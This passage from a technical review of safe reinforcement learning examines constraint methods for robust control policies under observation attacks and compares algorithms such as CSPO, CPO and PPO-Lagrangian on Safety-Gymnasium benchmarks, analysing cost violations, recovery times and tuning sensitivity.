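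RaC also rescales the constraint gradient to match the length of the return gradient, as Stooke and colleagues did. The fixed penalties lack this step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of an adjustable λ.

### Whether the agents met their limits

The best value of η differed between tasks. Under Robust Sarsa attacks on Walker2d, RaC-SA scored 4,858 at η = 10%, 4,564 at 20% and 1,679 at 50%. On HalfCheetah, it scored highest at 50%. RaC-Radial scored only 888 on HalfCheetah at 10% and 4,680 at 20%. Andam and colleagues found 20% the most consistent setting overall, but the main results use the best η for each task. Using RaC therefore means tuning η, the cap and the step size instead of the penalty weight.

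Comparing each agent's returns with and without attacks gives a rough check on the limit.

| Task and method | Allowed loss (η) | Return without attack | Worst-case return | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 50% | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 20% | 5,903 | 3,728 | 37% |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 20% | 2,276 | 1,074 | 53% |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 20% | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |
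| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 10% | 5,763 | 3,866 | 33% |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 10% | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |

Five of the six agents lost more than their limit allowed. This check is imperfect because the limit applies to discounted returns during training, when the policy still chooses actions at random, but the results suggest that η works more like a tuning parameter than an enforced limit. A λ stuck at its cap would explain the violations, although the strong effect of η in some tests suggests that λ sometimes responds.

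RaC-SA took 2.5 hours to train, 19 minutes longer than SA-Reg. RaC-Radial took 3.0 hours, 29 minutes longer than Radial + SA, and RaC-Mono took 3.2 hours, 27 minutes longer than WocaR-RL + SA. By contrast, a full set of attacks on one method in one task took 1,382 CPU-hours. An algorithm can't measure the worst-case return this thoroughly at every update, so it has to use a surrogate or a much weaker set of attacks.

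### Attacks that raise the return

A limit on the worst-case return doesn't ensure that a policy stays within a separate cost limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that chooses observations to maximise the attacked policy's reward. In a task where a simulated car must stay within a speed limit and between two boundaries, this attack raised the return of a PPO-Lagrangian policy from 561 to 625 and its cost from 0.16 to 184. The worst-case return doesn't reflect this attack, because the attack increased the return.

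SA-Reg's penalty, which keeps the actions similar under attack, helped only in some tasks. Under the same attack, the cost with this penalty was 12 in the speed task but 94 in a circling task, where the ordinary policy's cost was 89. Training on episodes attacked in this way reduced the cost to 0.04 in the speed task and 1.7 in the circling task, but it also lowered the return, from 447 to 275 in the circling task without attacks.

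Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, constrain the worst-case cost itself. They adapt WocaR-RL's critic to predict the highest cost that attacks could cause, and consider attacks that can grow stronger from one step to the next. As written, the critic's training target takes the lowest cost instead of the highest, which would defeat the critic's purpose. In one circling task, TCRL had a cost of 3.8 under an attack that could grow stronger in this way, compared with 25.3 for a policy trained against a maximum-cost attack. Under the maximum-cost attack itself, TCRL had the higher cost, 15.6 compared with 8.6.

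The growing attack is supposed to raise cost and lower reward. In another task, however, TCRL's reward rose from 760 to 900 under this attack, so the attack was not the worst case for reward. TCRL's cost limit is fixed in advance, but TCRL also uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce that limit.

### Replacing the Lagrangian

All three RaC methods store λ between updates, so they share the usual Lagrangian delay, which CPO and the safe gradient flow avoid. Using either of those two methods with RaC-Mono's limit would require a surrogate that is exactly zero at π_k. With the existing surrogate, CPO could treat every policy as infeasible and keep taking recovery steps that ignore the return.

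Applying Achiam and colleagues' bound to the attacked versions of both policies gives such a surrogate. It averages A_wc over the states that π_k visits under attack, with actions drawn from π^wc. This average is zero at π = π_k. But the algorithm would need episodes in which an attacker disturbs π_k, and the penalty methods were designed to avoid such episodes. Running them may be acceptable in a simulator.

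CPO would also have to repeat the convex relaxation for each step its line search tries. Andam and colleagues chose PPO partly to avoid this kind of computation. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method for limiting cost in individual states, which shows how the other parts might fit together. The method replaces the large divergence penalties from its theory with a trust region, and adds a recovery update and a line search.

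The safe gradient flow seems well suited to RaC-Mono because the slack is zero at every update. With exact measurements and a smooth constraint, no step it permits would lower the worst-case return. However, the worst-case return has a kink wherever the most harmful attack changes. Suppose a policy has one parameter x, and two attacks would leave it with returns of 10 + x and 10 − 2x. At x = 0 they do equal harm. An algorithm that accounts only for the first attack would move to x = 0.5 and predict a worst-case return of 10.5, but the second attack would reduce it to 9. A shorter step would also lower the worst-case return, so the solver would need a separate constraint for every attack that is close to the worst.

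The relative limit changes with each policy, so π_{k+1} can satisfy η|J(π_k)| and still break the next limit, η|J(π_{k+1})|, if its return is closer to zero than that of π_k. The flow's guarantee for a whole run assumes a fixed limit.

The closest tested method is SAFER (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data*). In each update, SAFER first finds the action probabilities that maximise reward within a cost limit and a KL trust region around π_k, computing a new multiplier from stored data. It then trains the network to imitate those probabilities, including when an attacker has chosen the observation to maximise cost. A second KL limit keeps the network's actions under attack close to those π_k would take without an attack.

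SAFER earned the same reward as methods that train on attacked episodes, with far fewer violations during training. But its cost limit applies to the policy without attacks, and the KL limits restrict the worst-case cost only indirectly.

FOCOPS keeps CPO's surrogate but stores its multiplier. In the 2022 experiments by Liu and colleagues, it also became much safer under attack when it trained on attacked episodes. No published work appears to have used CPO or the safe gradient flow to enforce either limit that RaC takes from π_k.

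## How the methods compare on common benchmarks

In most experiments so far, researchers have tested their own methods, often on tasks and settings they chose. Shared benchmarks limit that choice and make it possible to check whether different groups get the same result from the same algorithm.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym relied on a Python interface to the MuJoCo simulator that was no longer supported after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark directly on MuJoCo as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added robots, tasks and types of cost.

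Each navigation task is named after a robot and its goal. PointGoal is a goal-reaching task like the one described at the start, and in CarButton, a wheeled robot has to press whichever button is highlighted. A robot can incur a cost by entering a hazard, hitting a pillar, touching a fragile vase or running into a moving object. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as Ant or Humanoid earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for running too fast. The paper gives this cost as the speed itself. But unconstrained PPO had a cost of 976 on HalfCheetah in the C3PO experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, which looks more like a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold, out of 1,000 steps.

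The usual limit of 25 per episode is a convention that makes results in different tables comparable, and it isn't specific to any of the robots.

Many groups also share code. *OmniSafe* (2023) is a modular library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and SafePO, which Ji and colleagues released with their benchmark, contains 16 such algorithms.

### Why return and cost belong together

Ranking the methods by return alone would favour those that ignore the constraint. On CarButton, Milosevic and colleagues recorded a return of 18.2 and a cost of 378 for unconstrained PPO. Of the eight methods in their table, only PPO with PID control of λ stayed within the limit, and its return was −1.2. Ranking by cost alone could favour methods that earn no return. On a goal task with a four-legged robot, two of the methods that Ji and colleagues tested had zero cost and zero return, possibly because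 the robot never reached a goal.

Most tables treat a result above the cost limit as a failure and compare returns among the rest. With a limit of 25, a method with a cost of 25.2 fails and one with 24.8 passes, even if the costs vary by several units between runs.

The average cost also does not show how much cost varies between episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the distribution of episode costs during training on a car navigation task. CPO's mean cost was 16.75, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. With the paper's method, which adds a safety variable to the state, the mean was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero. Its task score was 2.81 against 2.91 for CPO, a difference well within the spread of scores.

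A final average also leaves out any violations earlier in training.

### Twelve methods on nine tasks

In a paper published in June 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared their method, CSPO, with eleven others on five locomotion and four navigation tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps, divided into 500 epochs, with five seeds per task. The table gives return and then cost for five of the methods, averaged over the last 100 epochs.

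| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 |
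| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. C-TRPO did so on all five locomotion tasks but exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, although its trust region is supposed to contain only safe policies. CPO also exceeded the limit on CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal. The surrogates used by C-TRPO and CPO seem to underestimate the cost more in navigation, where the layout changes from one episode to the next.

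Lagrangian training also exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. On Swimmer, a locomotion task, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a cost of 30.5. IPO, the barrier method, exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks.

CSPO did not always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS, 2,798 for PPO with PID control and 2,749 for C-TRPO. All four methods stayed within the cost limit, and CSPO's cost of 15.5 was well below it.

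The comparison favoured CSPO in one respect, because Belouadah and colleagues used different values of its correction strength α for locomotion and navigation but gave PPO-Lagrangian the same starting multiplier and step size on every task. They also list a single GAE parameter of 0.95 for every method. Achiam and colleagues used a lower value for cost in their harder tasks, and doing the same here might have reduced CPO's violations.

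### Which differences exceed the spread

Belouadah and colleagues give a 95% interval for each average. For return, CSPO's interval lies entirely above PPO-Lagrangian's on Hopper, and the two intervals overlap on the other eight tasks. CSPO's advantage over the standard baseline is therefore mostly that it kept to the limit, and the evidence for that is mixed. PPO-Lagrangian's average exceeded the limit of 25 on four tasks, but its whole interval lies above the limit only on Swimmer.

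The trust-region methods violate the constraint more clearly. C-TRPO's intervals lie entirely above the limit of 25 on CarButton, CarGoal and PointButton, as do CPO's on CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS leads CSPO by well more than the spread, C-TRPO by barely more, and PPO with PID control by slightly less.

Two methods can differ even if their intervals overlap, and intervals from five runs are unreliable. The averages are interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes the comparison steadier, but it can remove the one run in five that went badly wrong, which may be the most important one for a safety engineer.

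The C3PO table is a rough replication of the CSPO comparison, since it uses the same benchmark, limit and number of seeds. CPO and C-TRPO had costs of 33.5 and 34.0 on CarButton, almost the same as in the CSPO comparison, so their failure on this task seems reproducible. PPO-Lagrangian's results differed much more between the two tables. Its return on PointGoal was 9.4 in one table and 21.8 in the other, and on HalfCheetah it was 3,033 and 1,841. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods within either table. One reason may be that Milosevic and colleagues measured the final policy, whereas Belouadah and colleagues averaged over the last fifth of training.

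### How often policies broke the limit, and for how long

Belouadah and colleagues also measured what happened during training, using three quantities:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

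The next table gives time to safety and then the number of unsafe epochs. APPO is an augmented Lagrangian version of PPO, which makes it the method most similar to CSPO.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 66 | 4.1 / 116 | 7.1 / 112 | 6.5 / 144 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 116 | 5.0 / 142 | 11.8 / 214 | 12.3 / 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 123 | 4.6 / 139 | 14.0 / 122 | 8.9 / 135 |
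| Humanoid | 4.9 / 101 | 4.2 / 135 | 9.7 / 140 | 6.5 / 124 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 40 | 3.2 / 84 | 26.3 / 110 | 9.3 / 118 |

Across all nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian took between 1.4 and 8.9 times as long as CSPO to recover, as expected from the delay in its multiplier. CSPO recovered fastest on six tasks and APPO on the other three. On some tasks, such as CarGoal, the two differed by less than the spread between seeds. The improvement in recovery over PPO-Lagrangian may therefore come mostly from having a quadratic penalty, and less from CSPO's scaling by the cost gradient.

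On Ant, CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian, but both were above the limit for almost the same number of epochs. Dividing these counts by the recovery times gives roughly 24 short violations for CSPO and nine long ones for PPO-Lagrangian. If the counts cover the 350 epochs after the first 30% of training, CSPO was unsafe in about 35% of those epochs, although its final average was 24.5.

Some of these violations may be noise. Each epoch holds only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier example, a policy with a true average cost of 24 would have a measured average above 25 about 44% of the time. It would also appear to recover quickly, even if the algorithm did nothing to lower its cost.

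Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods on most tasks, so it barely distinguishes them. It is also unstable when returns are near zero. On CarButton, CSPO's value was 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347.

The published recovery results leave out CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO and cover only six methods, so they don't show whether trust-region methods break the limit less often during training. Ji and colleagues offer some evidence that trust-region methods oscillate less widely. In their experiments, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian oscillated around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below it. PID control reduced the time spent far above the limit.

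### The 2019 benchmark and its reruns

Lagrangian methods became the standard baseline partly because of a 2019 result that now looks less general. Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms on *Safety Gym*, which OpenAI released that November, and found that simple Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept to the limits better than CPO. Achiam, who had introduced CPO two years earlier, was one of the three researchers, so the comparison was unlikely to be biased against it.

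Much of the apparent difference between the algorithms comes from their implementations. When Ji and colleagues later reran OpenAI's code on four navigation tasks, CPO's costs were 2.0 to 3.65 times the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's were 0.5 to 0.96 times. With SafePO, their own implementation, CPO's costs fell to between 1.1 and 1.75 times the limit. On CarButton, CPO's cost was about 91 with OpenAI's code and 44 with SafePO, and Belouadah and colleagues later got 33. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose from 0.77 times the limit with OpenAI's code to 1.5 times with SafePO.

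The larger comparison by Ji and colleagues, on 20 navigation tasks, suggests another explanation for CPO's poor results, which is that it builds on TRPO. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on six tasks and CPO on twelve. TRPO-Lagrangian, which also builds on TRPO but stores its multiplier between updates, exceeded the limit on twelve as well. Average costs were 0.8 times the limit for PPO-Lagrangian, 1.2 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 1.3 for CPO. In this code at least, the choice between PPO and TRPO seems to matter more than whether the multiplier is stored or computed afresh at each update.

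In the *GUARD* benchmark (2023), Lagrangian methods were also the safest, followed by CPO-type methods. The CPO-type methods kept returns high but became less safe with more complex robots. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any reward on robot arms.

The 2019 ordering still broadly holds for navigation but not for locomotion. In the 2026 table, CPO had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on both Ant and Humanoid, with returns only 2% to 3% lower.

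### How much tuning each method needs

Few comparisons come from groups that did not develop any of the methods being compared. Even Ji and colleagues are not entirely neutral, since some of them also developed CUP, one of the methods they tested. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examined existing Lagrangian methods on eight tasks and found the results highly sensitive to the multiplier.

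*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a range of fixed multipliers on models that learn a new task from the record of their own attempts. The largest multiplier that kept the return above 75% of its unconstrained level was 1 in a small grid world, 10 on CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 on PointGoal and Ant. A multiplier that works for one robot may therefore be three times too large for another on the same kind of task.

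An adjustable λ still needs a starting value and a step size. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe library's code, high values may reduce reward and low ones may lead to violations. Belouadah and colleagues saw the same pattern in PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO was less sensitive, though starting λ at 0.1 instead of 0.001 still lowered its return and left part of the cost limit unused. They also tried setting α automatically from the size of the violation, which controlled costs about as well as a fixed α but did not consistently improve returns.

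Ding and colleagues say PID control is hard to tune because it has three gains, which may explain its low returns on PointGoal and CarGoal. Milosevic and colleagues also found a return of only 6.1 on PointGoal, but they took their baseline settings from Ji and colleagues, who had seen low returns from PID control on both tasks. The agreement may reflect the shared settings more than a weakness of PID control. However, *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, and treats both PID control and the ordinary multiplier as special cases. Its favourable results again come from the method's own developers.

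### Computing cost and safe starts

In the 2026 comparison, each update used 20,000 steps of data. The methods built on PPO could make up to ten passes through these data in batches of 512, or about 390 gradient steps. CSPO also computes one extra gradient of the cost surrogate per update, which adds at most about one more pass. CPO takes a single policy step, but finding that step takes up to 15 conjugate gradient iterations per linear system, and the line search tries up to 15 step lengths. Belouadah and colleagues describe this as computationally demanding but publish no run times. With two hidden layers of 64 units, either kind of update probably takes little computation compared with simulating the robot. The difference would matter more for large networks.

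| Method | Main extra work per update | Main settings | If π_0 exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | almost none | starting λ, multiplier step size | λ rises until cost falls |
| PPO with PID | almost none | three gains | λ responds at once, then keeps rising |
| CSPO | one cost gradient | α, starting λ, multiplier step size | a penalty supplements λ |
| CPO | conjugate gradient, line search | trust region size, GAE for cost | recovery steps ignore reward |
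| C-TRPO | conjugate gradient, line search | trust region size, barrier strength | cost steps come first |
| IPO | almost none | barrier strength t | the barrier is undefined |

These benchmarks usually start training from a random network. On a navigation task, that network may already exceed the limit, so the run cannot test a guarantee that assumes a feasible initial policy π_0. Locomotion tasks are a fairer test, because a robot that hasn't learned to run can't break a speed limit. IPO still ended with costs of 26.6 on Ant and 30.4 on Humanoid, so an unsafe start probably doesn't explain those violations. The twelve methods did not include CRPO, the Lyapunov methods or the safe gradient flow.
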